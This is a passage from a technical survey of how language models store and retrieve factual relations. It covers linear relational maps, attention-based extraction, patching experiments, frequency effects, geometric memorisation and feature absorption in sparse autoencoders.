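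Most of the evidence supports the second set of predictions for ordinary facts. The network succeeded on withheld relations only when it had learned a similar one, and the prominence of the answer predicted faithfulness fairly well except where there were very few or very many answers. But the swap test shows that some part of the map must still pick the right attribute from those the state favours, and b can do this only in some cases.

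One footballer might be born in France and play for Algeria, while another is born in Algeria and plays for France. If a shared matrix gives France and Algeria the same score for both men, the map will give both men the same country for any choice of b, because b adds the same amount to France's score each time. To answer correctly for both, the map would need a matrix that separates the country of birth from the country played for.

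Arithmetic doesn't provide this test, even though all its relations share the same subjects and much the same answers. Suppose the score of answer y for the number x is xy − y²/2, which is highest at y = x. If b adds 3y to the score, the highest point moves to x + 3, so one matrix can serve every addition. This works because numbers are ordered, and countries have no such order. Fathers and mothers would be a harder test than capitals and largest cities, since both answers are people's names, but the maps for these two relations almost never give the right answer. A pair such as country of birth and country played for, with the same people and the same possible answers, would show more clearly whether the matrix itself encodes the relation.

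## Tracing how a model retrieves an attribute

A fitted map computes the final state from the subject's state in one step, while the model uses many attention and feed-forward blocks. To find out what these blocks do, researchers disable some of them, or replace a state with one from another prompt (patching), and measure how the prediction changes.

### Three stages of recall

Most of this work builds on *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, by Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023). They studied a 48-layer version of GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J. For each model, they used about 1,200 facts that it completed correctly, such as that Apple owns Beats Music.

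Only attention moves information between positions, so Geva and colleagues stopped the final position from attending to chosen tokens, for 9 layers at a time in GPT-2 and 5 in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt in earlier layers reduced it by 35 to 45%. Information about the relation therefore reaches the final position before information about the subject, whichever comes first in the prompt.

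They then multiplied the state at the subject's last token by the output vectors, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens and measured what share appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, ignoring common words. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. The same test on the average of the name's input vectors gave only 4% in GPT-2 and 12% in GPT-J. Switching off ten early feed-forward blocks at this position lowered the share in GPT-2 by about 88%, while switching off attention blocks lowered it by less than 30%, so early feed-forward blocks add most of the attributes. The measure is loose because the state contains related words as well as facts. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the top tokens included "Thailand" and "Bangkok" as well as "Indonesia" and "Jakarta".

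The last stage is extraction. For 68% of the facts in GPT-2, at least one attention block added to the final position a vector whose top token was the answer. Feed-forward blocks did this for 31%. When attention extracted the answer, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's state, so attention wasn't just copying the most prominent word.

### Where an affine map fits in

An affine map fitted to a middle layer starts from a subject state that already contains the attributes, so it can replace the extraction step. The prompt used for fitting supplies the relation, which determines the map's matrix W and bias b. The map can't replace the early layers that add the attributes, which is consistent with Hernandez and colleagues' finding that maps from the name's input vector did poorly.

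There is a reason to expect extraction to be roughly linear. An attention block consists of several heads. Each head gives every earlier position a weight, multiplies the state there by a fixed matrix, and adds the weighted result to the current position. If head h has the matrix Mₕ and gives the subject's state s the weight aₕ, the heads together add

(a₁M₁ + a₂M₂ + … )s

With fixed weights, the weighted sum of the heads' outputs is a linear map of the subject's state. Suppose one head maps the state for "Japan" to a vector that raises the score of "Tokyo" by 5, and another maps it to a vector that raises the score of "yen" by 5. If a prompt about capitals gives these heads weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the score of "Tokyo" rises by 4 and the score of "yen" by 1. A prompt about currencies could reverse the weights. Each relation would then have its own matrix made from shared parts, much like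 the compressed maps that Christ and colleagues trained.

This only approximates real extraction. The weights can depend on the subject as well as the relation, layer normalisation rescales the states, and later feed-forward blocks are not linear. But there is evidence that the relation does control the weights. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) compared prompts that differed only in the relation or only in a year. In four models of about 8 billion parameters, the set of heads that attended to the subject changed much more with the relation than with the year. Removing what the most relation-sensitive heads copied from the subject also disrupted correct predictions.

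Probes can also identify the relation from the heads' outputs. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained probes on what each head adds just before the model writes the object. With five examples for each of five relations, the probes identified the relation 91% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 65% when the probes used only what the heads copied from the first entity's last token, so much of the information about the relation comes from other words. Popovič and Färber warn that their analysis explains the probe's decisions and not the model's computation.

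### What newer models change

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, confirmed that the subject's state is ready in early layers. They froze the state at one layer by copying it into all later layers, and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still gave the right answer. On average, this was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. In most of their prompts, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the relation came before the subject, so the state at "Merkel" could already depend on the relation.

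They also searched for the smallest set of layers that the subject's state has to pass through. In the other layers, they replaced Merkel's state with Bill Gates's, which on its own would make the model answer "English" instead of "German". Most facts needed several layers but not all the early ones. The set skipped at least one layer for 33% of facts in Llama and 79% in Qwen. For about 80% of facts in both models, a second set also worked, and it was usually longer and ended much deeper in the network.

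One of their tests is a problem for any map that starts from a single state. They inserted the finished state for Merkel into all later layers but used Gates's states in the earlier ones. Llama then failed on 45% of facts and Qwen on 56%. Attention had apparently carried useful information from the earlier layers to other positions, which a map from one layer would miss. However, some failures may have occurred because the earlier layers were also supplying information about the wrong person.

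The blocks that matter for retrieving an attribute differ between model families. Minyeong Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* Early feed-forward blocks were important in GPT models and most Llama models, as Geva and colleagues had found. In models based on Qwen, early attention blocks also contributed heavily.

### When the answer depends on the year

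Cristiano Ronaldo played for Real Madrid in 2010 and Juventus in 2020, so a map that always gives the same club for Ronaldo is wrong for at least one of these years. Niwa and colleagues studied facts that change over time, like this one, with prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for".

In these experiments, the year affected the answer by two routes. Attention carried the year to the subject's tokens in the early and middle layers, and directly to the final position from the middle layers onwards. Blocking either route made the right answer less likely, and for most prompts the model used both.

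Patching the subject's state from a prompt about one year into the same prompt about another year raised the score of the first year's answer and lowered the score of the second year's. The scores of the subject's answers for other years hardly changed. A general "2010" vector, estimated from other subjects, produced at most about a quarter of the effect. So the subject's state depends on what was true of that subject in that year.

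One map for "played for" could therefore give both clubs, because Ronaldo's state is different in the two prompts. But the map would miss whatever the direct route contributes. Changing b for each year wouldn't fix this, because b is the same for every player and they didn't all play for Juventus in 2020. A single map also needs the year to come before the name, as it always does in Niwa and colleagues' prompts. Otherwise the state at the name couldn't contain the year, because a token can't attend to later ones.

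### A vector that turns countries into capitals

In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found that a late feed-forward block, rather than attention, sometimes supplies the answer. They prompted models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters with examples of a task, such as naming capitals, capitalising words or forming past tenses, followed by a new case to complete. In GPT-2 Medium, the top prediction from the state at the final position changed from "Poland" to "Warsaw" after a feed-forward block added its vector.

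A small example shows how one vector could shift a model's prediction from any country to its capital. Suppose the output vectors are Poland (1, 0, 0), Warsaw (1, 0, 1), China (0, 1, 0) and Beijing (0, 1, 1). A final state of (3, 0, −1) has a dot product of 3 with Poland and 2 with Warsaw, so it favours Poland. Adding (0, 0, 2) raises Warsaw to 4 and leaves Poland at 3. The same addition changes (0, 3, −1) from favouring China to favouring Beijing. It works for both countries because the added vector is zero in the two components that identify the country.

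Merullo and colleagues tested this by taking the vector from a prompt about one country and inserting it into unrelated prompts where the model was about to repeat a second country's name. The second country's capital became the top answer 21.3% of the time, and the effect was weaker in GPT-J. A vector that encoded only "Warsaw" could not produce "Beijing", so part of it is reusable across countries. But the low success rate suggests it is only part of how the model finds capitals.

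They found no sign of the mechanism for many-to-one relations, including the one from an animal to its class. We would expect this from a constant offset.

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, also found offsets for capitals in a later model, Llama-2-7B. They tested sums of hidden states such as Athens − Greece + China, and the nearest word was the correct capital (here, Beijing) in 47% of cases. When they multiplied every state by the sum of the matrices of 80 attention heads known to copy the meanings of words, accuracy rose to 80%. The model was about as accurate when it named capitals itself after five examples. The 80% is a stronger result than the same score on the original word2vec test, which made the task easier by excluding the words in the question from the possible answers.

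The improvement suggests that spelling and other information in the raw states hides the offset. But many other relations still failed, including some many-to-one relations. Opposites can't work, because the offset from "possible" to "impossible" would have to equal the offset from "impossible" to "possible". On the website for *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, the researchers suggest that their capital offsets may be the same vectors Merullo and colleagues found. This remains a guess, because the researchers measured distances between states and didn't insert their offsets into the model.

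### Facts stated in the prompt

Merullo and colleagues also found that the feed-forward mechanism is specific to facts the model has to recall. When the prompt stated the answer, models could still copy it after the researchers removed many feed-forward blocks.

Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, studied how a model finds the right fact in such a prompt. The prompts listed facts about invented situations, such as "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth", and then asked what one of the people eats. Zhou compared the states at the end of the prompt for different questions about the same list. The hypothesis is that

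h = c + aₚ

where c depends on the list and aₚ depends only on whether the relevant fact comes first, second or later. Subtracting the state for a question about the first fact from the state for one about the second removes c and leaves a₂ − a₁. This difference should be the same for any names and foods.

Zhou averaged such differences over many lists of four facts and added the result to the state for a question about a new list. If the vector represents "the second fact instead of the first", the model should now answer a question about Petra with "amaranth". In a separate test, Zhou replaced the whole state with one from a different list and a question about a fact in a different position. The model should then answer with the fact in that new position in the original list. The table shows how often the model gave the predicted answer.

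| Change to the state | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add average vector, lists | 84% | 54% | 36% |
| Add average vector, short paragraphs | 45% | 42% | 14% |
| Insert whole state from another list | 81% | 72% | 51% |

Random vectors of the same length almost never produced the predicted answer. When Zhou inserted the state the model computes for the other question about the same list, the answer changed as intended in 92 to 97% of cases. The average vector therefore reproduces most of that state's effect in Qwen but less than half of it in Llama.

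A name and its fact usually have the same position in their respective orders, so Zhou also used lists in which the positions differ. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In each model, the state was closer to the average for the fact's position than to the average for the name's position in at least 96% of such questions.

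A fixed map from a person to a food can't work for these prompts, because Petra may eat something else in the next list. An offset between positions stays the same from list to list, and it isn't specific to a relation. Zhou rescaled the vector from lists about eating and tried it on lists about what people own, which city they visited or what instrument they play. It worked almost as well as vectors fitted to those relations. So the claim that each relation has its own affine map applies to remembered facts. This also helps explain why, in Hernandez and colleagues' test with false statements, their map could often recover the true answer even though GPT-J repeated the false one.

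The evidence comes mostly from short, regular lists, and the effect depends heavily on the layer. In one series of tests on Gemma, the vector worked 44% of the time at layer 22 and never at layer 23, where the state was already starting to contain the answer. The position of the fact explained only 29% of the variation between questions in Gemma, compared with 66% in Qwen.

### How context moves a concept

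In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) measured how a model's state for a word changes with the text before it. "Transform" in the title refers to this change, not to turning "owl" into "bird". For about 1,000 words, they compared a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept:", with prompts about the word's category, sensory properties, typical situations, associated feelings or general knowledge.

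Hu and colleagues found that a prompt about categories moves words in different ways, with no single direction dominating. The main axis of variation accounted for only 7 to 15% of the variance in the movements. The movements were still partly aligned, since the reported figures imply a typical angle of 38 to 50 degrees between a word's movement and the average movement, whereas random directions would give about 90. An average vector is therefore a useful approximation of the change, but it leaves out a lot.

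The variation around the average direction is partly systematic. Concrete words tended to stay closer to that direction than abstract ones, and words with many close neighbours in meaning tended to move less. The pattern also carried over between models. Hu and colleagues predicted how a word would move in Llama, Ministral or Gemma by averaging the movements of other words in that model, giving more weight to words that moved in a similar way in Qwen. These predictions were better than predictions made with those weights shuffled.

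The result counts against describing a context by a constant offset, but not against an affine map, which can move different states in different directions. Hu and colleagues didn't fit an affine map. They also didn't edit any states, so they don't know whether these movements affect the model's answers.

### What an intervention can establish

Successful edits with inverse maps and parent vectors show that later layers respond to those directions, but the model might normally use different ones.

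Suppose later layers compute Rome's score minus Paris's as x + 3y, where x and y are numbers in the subject's state. In ordinary text, x is −2 for landmarks in Paris and 2 for landmarks in Rome, and y is always 0. Adding 1 to y for the Eiffel Tower changes the difference from −2 to 1, so the model answers "Rome". The edit works even though y is the same for landmarks in both cities in ordinary text.

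Patching in a state from a real prompt, as Niwa and colleagues and Zhou did, reduces this risk because the model produces that state in ordinary use. But the rest of the network is still processing a different prompt, so the combination may never occur naturally. Hochman and colleagues likewise say that the model can retrieve a fact through their alternative sets of layers when researchers intervene, but that it is unclear whether it uses them otherwise. Where these sets ended also depended on how the researchers intervened. In Llama, they ended on average at layer 14 when the skipped layers received another person's states, and at layer 18 when they received an earlier state of the same person.

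Disabling a component can instead understate its importance, because another component may take over. Minyeong Choe and colleagues added noise to the subject's name and then restored the output of one block at a time. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, restoring early attention blocks helped a lot. Yet when they restored the state and corrupted only the most important attention layer, the benefit fell by just 8%. Corrupting the most important feed-forward layer instead reduced it by 84%. Attention looked important again when they switched it off completely in five layers at a time. They suggest that information can bypass a single blocked attention layer.

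Locating a fact doesn't show where to edit it. Geva and colleagues cite work by Hase and others, who changed facts by editing weights in places other than where tracing methods had located the facts.

A useful test of a fitted map would be to take an ordinary subject state and remove only the directions the map uses for capitals. If the model could no longer name a country's capital but could still name its currency, this would be good evidence that it normally relies on those directions. If it could still name the capital, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might have retrieved it another way.

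## Why linear relations arise in training

Language models are trained to predict the next token, an objective that doesn't explicitly require linear maps. Yet a single affine map reproduces most of a model's answers about countries' capitals, while a map fitted the same way almost always fails for companies' CEOs. Researchers have looked for the reason in how often the training text mentions a fact, how networks store facts, and what a model's predictions imply about its hidden states.

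### How often subject and object appear together

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025), Merullo, Smith and colleagues counted how often the subject and object of a fact occurred together in the training text. They used 24 of Hernandez and colleagues' factual relations and three models: GPT-J and two sizes of OLMo, a family of open models with published training data. For OLMo, they could count co-occurrences in the text used up to each of eight points in training, from 41 billion tokens to 2 trillion.

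One study judged linearity mainly by edits with the inverse map, because half-trained models often repeat one answer, which inflates faithfulness. The success of these edits correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and object appeared together, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for that of the object alone.

Edits succeeded more than 90% of the time, on average, once a relation's subjects and objects had appeared together often enough. The threshold was about 1,000 co-occurrences for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. It didn't matter when in training a model reached its threshold, so even an early checkpoint had good linear maps for very common relations. Some relations below the threshold were linear too. The smallest model needed the most exposure, but three models are too few to establish an effect of size.

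Linearity also rose with the model's accuracy (correlation 0.74), although one was sometimes much higher than the other. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but edits worked for only 44%. A star and its constellation appeared together only 21 times on average. For foods and their countries, at one point in training, edits already worked 65% of the time while accuracy was only 42%.

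If frequency and linearity are correlated, it should be possible to estimate one from the other. Merullo and colleagues trained a regression on OLMo to predict how often a term appears in the training text, then applied it to GPT-J and to relations left out of the fitting. When the regression used measures of linearity, 65% of its estimates for objects were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 42% when it used only the model's accuracy and probabilities, and 31% for always guessing the average. The linearity measures helped much less when the regression was trained on GPT-J and applied to OLMo (49%, against 41% for both alternatives).

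Individual estimates can be far off. "Princess Diana" appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's training text. The regression estimated 5,826 when the map started from Prince William and 131 when it started from Prince Harry. The regression could still be useful for checking whether a model's secret training data contains much about a subject, but not for counting mentions of one person.

### Frequency or the number of answers?

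Rohweder and colleagues made a similar comparison for OLMo-3-7B and found weaker links. The rank correlation with faithfulness was 0.46 for subject and object together, 0.57 for the object alone and 0.14 for the subject alone, all below the 0.74 for their entity lens. The two teams' results are not directly comparable, because one measured edits and the other faithfulness, but they cast doubt on the idea that co-occurrence is the main cause.

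Frequency is also hard to separate from the number of possible answers. Many subjects share the same country or language, and those names are common, while nearly every subject has a different CEO or mother, whose name is rarer. Rohweder and colleagues found that maps were less faithful when a large share of the documents mentioning an object also mentioned the particular subject (a correlation of −0.41). That share is usually high when an answer belongs to only one subject. Frequent co-occurrence may therefore predict linearity partly because it tends to be higher for answers that many subjects share.

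Merullo and colleagues say they can't draw causal conclusions, because that would require retraining models on altered text. Their correlation for eight common-sense relations, such as fruits and their colours, was much lower, at 0.42. They warn that co-occurrence is a poor measure for these relations, since a text can describe what a historian does without using the word "historian".

Linearity reflects more than how well a model knows a relation, though. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, assigned an arbitrary label to each answer of a known relation, such as "crab" to Europe and "zebra" to Asia. They trained models to connect Paris with "crab", without mentioning continents, and tested whether the models also connected Munich with "crab". Across 70 relations, success correlated with how well a linear probe could read the original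 answer before this training, at 0.87 to 0.92 within each of 11 models. Controlling for the model's accuracy on the original relation, the frequency of the subjects, and the numbers of answers and training subjects lowered the correlations to 0.70 to 0.82.

A model can reproduce facts from two relations equally well but extend only one of the relations to new cases. Co-occurrence may still have an effect, because the researchers controlled only for subject frequency, which was the weakest predictor in Rohweder and colleagues' comparison.

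### Storing facts in a matrix

Even if repetition produces linear relations, it isn't obvious why, because a model could memorise frequent facts in a form that no linear map can decode. Researchers have studied small transformers that learn only facts to see what forms are possible.

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, give every token a fixed random vector and store the facts in the network's weights. For one relation, the matrix is a sum with one term per fact:

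W = Σ u(object) e(subject)ᵀ

Here e is a subject's unit-length input vector and u is an object's output vector. Multiplying W by the vector for France gives the vector for Paris plus a little interference from every other fact, because random vectors are only nearly perpendicular. The right answer still gets the highest score if there aren't too many facts. Up to logarithmic factors, a d × d matrix can hold about d² facts, but only d if the subjects' vectors must be exactly perpendicular.

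When there are several relations, attention adds the vectors for the subject and the relation, and a feed-forward block maps this sum to the answer. This requires a number of weights roughly proportional to the number of facts, and Nichani and colleagues prove that no method can do much better. They assume that different relations never share an answer. For example, no capital is also a president. In a simplified model with many more subjects than relations, training passes through a stage in which the model uses only the relation and ignores the subject, so when asked for a country's capital it names a capital at random. They regard this as a form of hallucination.

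A memory like this contains a linear map, the matrix W, but the facts are stored in W rather than in the subjects' vectors. A probe trained on half the countries would fail on the rest, because a random vector for Japan contains no information about Tokyo. A Jacobian map fitted to the same half could succeed, because if the memory is purely linear, its Jacobian at France is W, which already stores the link from Japan to Tokyo. Hernandez and colleagues' success with new subjects therefore doesn't show that the subjects' states contained the facts. Probes tested on new subjects are better evidence for that.

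### Storing facts in the subject's vector

In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues let the network learn the subjects' vectors too. Each of N subjects has one random answer for each of R relations, and all relations share a pool of N answers. For example, the same person can be Ann's mother and Bob's boss, so the network has to use the relation to choose among a subject's answers.

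Their proof gives every entity a code made of 1s and −1s. A subject's vector is a stack of codes, one for each of its R answers. Codes of 12 numbers can distinguish 4,096 entities, since 2¹² = 4,096, but some would differ in only one place, so the proof uses codes six times as long, with 72 numbers. The dot product of a code with itself is then 72, and its dot product with any other code can be kept to 54 or less, so the right answer always scores highest. Codes chosen at random meet this condition with probability at least 96%.

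The length of a code grows with the logarithm of N because each extra number doubles the supply of codes. Each relation needs its own block, and one more number identifies the relation, so the full dimension is

d = 6R · log₂N + 1

For 4,096 subjects and 8 relations, this is 6 × 8 × 12 + 1 = 577. Doubling the number of subjects adds only 48 dimensions, while doubling the number of relations adds 576.

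A small network can then select the right block. Suppose Beth's code is (1, −1) and Carla's is (−1, −1). Ann's mother is Beth and her boss is Carla, so Ann's vector contains (1, −1, −1, −1). The question is about relation 2, the boss. For each block, the network computes a penalty p, which is twice the difference between the block's number and the relation's number. Here p is 2 for the first block and 0 for the second. The network replaces each number v in a block by

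max(v − p, 0) − max(−v − p, 0)

With p = 0, this leaves v unchanged. With p = 2 or more, it gives 0, because v is always 1 or −1. The result is (0, 0, −1, −1), and adding the two blocks gives (−1, −1), which is Carla. The network itself contains no facts about Ann. In another version, attention heads make the selection, with one head per relation.

This design would explain why relations are linear. A matrix that copies the second block and ignores the first maps every subject to their boss, including subjects that weren't used to find the matrix.

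### What trained networks do

The proof shows that such a solution exists but not that training finds it, so Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. With learned vectors, 128 dimensions, far fewer than the formula's 1,153, were enough for up to 16 relations. The formula is therefore a loose upper limit, and the rate of growth is more informative. With 8 relations, the dimension needed grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects. With fixed random vectors, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of subjects, or to the square root of that number if the feed-forward block could also widen.

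The saving is smaller than it seems, because the facts have moved from the network into the table of subject vectors. The table holds a separate 128-dimensional vector for each of the 4,096 subjects, which takes 524,288 numbers, or eight for each of the 65,536 facts. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the total number of parameters is similar in both designs.

Linear probes read the answers for held-out subjects almost perfectly from the learned vectors but only at chance level from the fixed random ones. The researchers then froze the trained network and replaced all the facts with new random ones. They used the fitted probes to calculate a new vector for each subject, so that the probes would read the new answers from it. Given these vectors, the frozen network produced many of the new answers, so it had learned a general way of selecting answers. The same procedure gave results close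 to chance in the network trained with fixed random vectors.

The network's errors are also consistent with this explanation. With only 48 dimensions for 16 relations, it was right 59% of the time, and 84% of its errors were answers to another question about the same subject, such as naming Ann's boss instead of her mother. The figure would be 0.4% by chance, and it was 39% for a network with fixed vectors and similar accuracy.

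Questions with two steps, such as "Who is the mother of Ann's boss?", require much more storage if the network answers in one go. Ann's vector contains her boss's code but not the boss's own stack of answers, so the network must either hold a lookup table for all N × R facts or store the answer to every two-step question in Ann's vector. With 8 relations there are 64 such questions, and at 72 numbers each, their answers take 4,608 dimensions instead of 576. If the network first writes down the boss's name, "Carla", it can look up Carla's vector and select again, so the original size is nearly enough. In experiments with 2,048 subjects and 256 dimensions, networks that wrote down the intermediate answers were almost perfect even with four steps and 16 relations. Without intermediate answers, accuracy fell sharply as the number of steps and relations grew.

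### Why training would prefer one form

Both ways of storing facts can fit the training data perfectly, and researchers only partly understand why training often produces the second. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained models to memorise which points in a network are linked. The learned vectors also reflected how many links separated points that were not directly linked, including points that never appeared together in training.

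Noroozizadeh and colleagues found such vectors even where a lookup table would have been just as compact and easier to learn, which suggests that a lack of space doesn't explain them. In a simplified model without middle layers, they traced the effect to how training favours the leading eigenvectors of the table of links. This resembles the co-occurrence account of is-a hierarchies. It is not yet known whether it also explains what happens in full transformers.

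Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues argue in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) that gradient descent, the standard training method, favours linear structure. They prove that if the hidden states stay fixed while the output vectors train on a particular part of the prediction task, those vectors come to encode concepts linearly. This result helps explain why models represent concepts as directions, but it doesn't directly cover maps from subjects to objects.

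### Probes in pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for stacked answers in five pretrained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Their probes predict the output vector of the answer's first token from the hidden state at the subject's name. They scored the probes by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the right answer's rank, so a right answer in second place counts as 0.5. At the best layer, the average score was 0.69 for people, 0.58 for companies and 0.44 for films.

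But the name's input vectors alone scored 0.44 for people and, based on the published scores for each model, about 0.29 for films. Names themselves carry information, since "Giovanni" suggests both a man and Italian. The model's layers therefore account for roughly 0.25 of the score for people and 0.15 for films. On facts from Wikipedia that the models knew, the probes' first choice was right 53 to 55% of the time, compared with 14 to 18% for always guessing the most common answer.

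The researchers did not repeat the freeze-and-swap test in these models, and they acknowledge that the evidence is only correlational, but it fits the stages of recall that Geva and colleagues described. Rohweder and colleagues point out that the two forms of storage can coexist in such a model. The early layers can look up facts by name, as in the memory that Nichani and colleagues describe, and write them into the subject's state. Later layers then select from that state.

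### Models that make the same predictions

The all-or-none theorem of Marconato and colleagues shows that, under certain conditions, if one model has a linear relation, so does every model that makes the same predictions. The relation is then not an accident of one model, even though models with the same predictions can have different hidden states.

The core of the argument is short. If two models make the same predictions, the parts of their final states that affect those predictions differ only by an invertible matrix M. Suppose the first model's final state is s after a sentence about France and t after the same sentence followed by a question, and the relation is linear, so t = As + a. The second model's states are Ms and Mt, and

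Mt = (MAM⁻¹)(Ms) + Ma

This is also an affine map, with matrix MAM⁻¹ and added vector Ma, so the relation is linear in the second model too.

The theorem requires the two models to share a vocabulary and make exactly the same predictions on every text. The linear relation must also lie entirely in the parts of the final states and output vectors that affect predictions. This is needed because a model can carry information in its final state that changes no token's score, and another model with the same predictions could distort that information in any way. This second condition holds if both the final states and the differences between output vectors span the whole space.

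The theorem doesn't establish whether any given relation is linear, or why. Marconato and colleagues set out to explain why linear properties are so widespread, but leave their origin to future work. The theorem does narrow the possible explanations, because where its conditions hold, the network's design and training method can make a relation linear at the last layer only by changing what the model predicts. The theorem doesn't cover the middle layers, where Hernandez and colleagues fitted their maps.

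Exact agreement is also unrealistic. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence and still have dissimilar representations, because the divergence gives little weight to unlikely tokens. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, the divergence hardly changes, but the natural logarithms of the probabilities differ by 6.9, and the hidden states have to produce that difference. The paper also defines another distance between models that guarantees similar representations when it is small.

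There is also some evidence that predictions don't fully explain linear relations. Researchers often see parallel offsets, such as those from "easy" to "easiest" and from "lucky" to "luckiest", when they plot complete vectors, but the theory guarantees them only for the part that affects predictions. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the architecture or training method may favour some of the equivalent models over others.

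### Which observations would separate the explanations

Most of these explanations are compatible. Repetition may make the early layers' lookup reliable enough for a linear map to read the answer from the subject's state. If the relation is also linear at the last layer, then under the theorem's conditions it will be linear there in any model with the same predictions. The explanations disagree, however, about whether repetition itself matters and whether a layer's facts are in its weights or in the states it receives.

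To test whether repetition matters, researchers could train two small models on the same text, except that one sees companies mentioned with their CEOs far more often. If a linear map then works for CEOs only in that model, repetition matters even when every subject has a different answer. If it fails in both, the number of answers is a more likely cause. The experiments with random facts suggest that having many answers is not an obstacle in itself, because every relation had 4,096 different answers and linear probes could still recover them. But each name in those experiments was a single token with its own trainable vector, which is much easier than composing "Tim Cook" from parts.

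The freeze-and-swap test could help show where a pretrained model stores its facts. Researchers could write a whole set of invented facts into the subjects' middle-layer states and leave the later layers unchanged. If the model then gave the invented answers, the later layers would be selecting facts from those states, not looking them up by the subject's name. Hernandez and colleagues' edits are a limited version of this test, since they changed one fact at a time to an answer that the model already gave for another subject. Errors could also help, because a model that selects from several facts held in the subject's state should sometimes give the city where a person died when asked where they were born. In the early stage of training that Nichani and colleagues describe, the model instead predicts a random birthplace.

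The effects of predictions and training methods are the hardest to separate. One could train a second model with a different architecture to match the first model's predictions as closely as possible, using Nielsen and colleagues' distance instead of KL divergence. If a relation were then linear at the last layer of only one model, either the models' predictions would still differ too much or the relation would depend on parts of the state that don't affect predictions.

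## Hierarchies in features found without labels

The studies described so far start from concepts that people have already listed, such as WordNet's animals or pairs of countries and capitals, and look for them in the model. Researchers using sparse autoencoders instead train them on unlabelled hidden states and only afterwards compare the features they find with human concepts. If a model organises its concepts in a hierarchy, both parent and child concepts should appear among these features. They often do, but the training method tends to distort the parent features.

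A sparse autoencoder is a small network with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns a hidden state x into a long list of activations, f = max(0, Wₑx + bₑ), most of which are zero. The decoder rebuilds the state as a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one for each feature, so x̂ = W_d f + b_d. A dictionary for Gemma-2-2B can have 65,536 features for states of 2,304 numbers, with about 40 features active per token. Training minimises the reconstruction error and penalises or limits feature activity. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active.

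### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary often splits a general feature into several specific ones. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one feature in Gemma-2-2B for tokens that start with a capital "L" and another for those that start with a lowercase "l". They consider this fairly harmless because both parts are easy to identify. But splitting can also remove the general feature. If a dictionary has features for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general, a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model has no general concept of punctuation.

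Absorption is harder to notice because the general feature remains but stops activating on some of the words it should cover. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 features, one feature was active on female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding feature was no longer active on "Lily", which had its own feature.

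A two-dimensional example shows why this happens. Suppose the model represents "animal" as (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) if the animal is a dog, so the state is (1, 0) for a cat and (1, 1) for a dog. A faithful dictionary has an animal feature that reads the first number and writes (1, 0), and a dog feature that reads the second number and writes (0, 1). Both features are active for a dog.

In the absorbed dictionary, the animal feature subtracts the second number from the first before setting negative results to zero, so it is inactive for a dog. The dog feature now writes (1, 1), which includes the animal part. Both dictionaries reconstruct both states perfectly, but their activations differ.

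| State | Faithful: animal, dog | Total activation | Absorbed: animal, dog | Total activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| dog (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 2 | 0, 1 | 1 |

A penalty on total activation therefore favours the absorbed dictionary. Chanin and colleagues prove this for every intermediate degree of absorption δ, where the animal feature has activation 1 − δ on dogs and the dog feature adds the vector (δ, 1). If dogs make up a share p of the tokens and other animals a share q, the average activation is p(2 − δ) + q. This average falls steadily as δ rises from 0 to 1, while the reconstruction stays perfect.

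Their proof lets the dog feature's vector grow longer, so it understates the sparsity penalty under absorption for many real autoencoders. If every decoder vector must have length 1, the dog feature needs an activation of 1.41 to produce (1, 1). This is still less than 2, so the conclusion holds.

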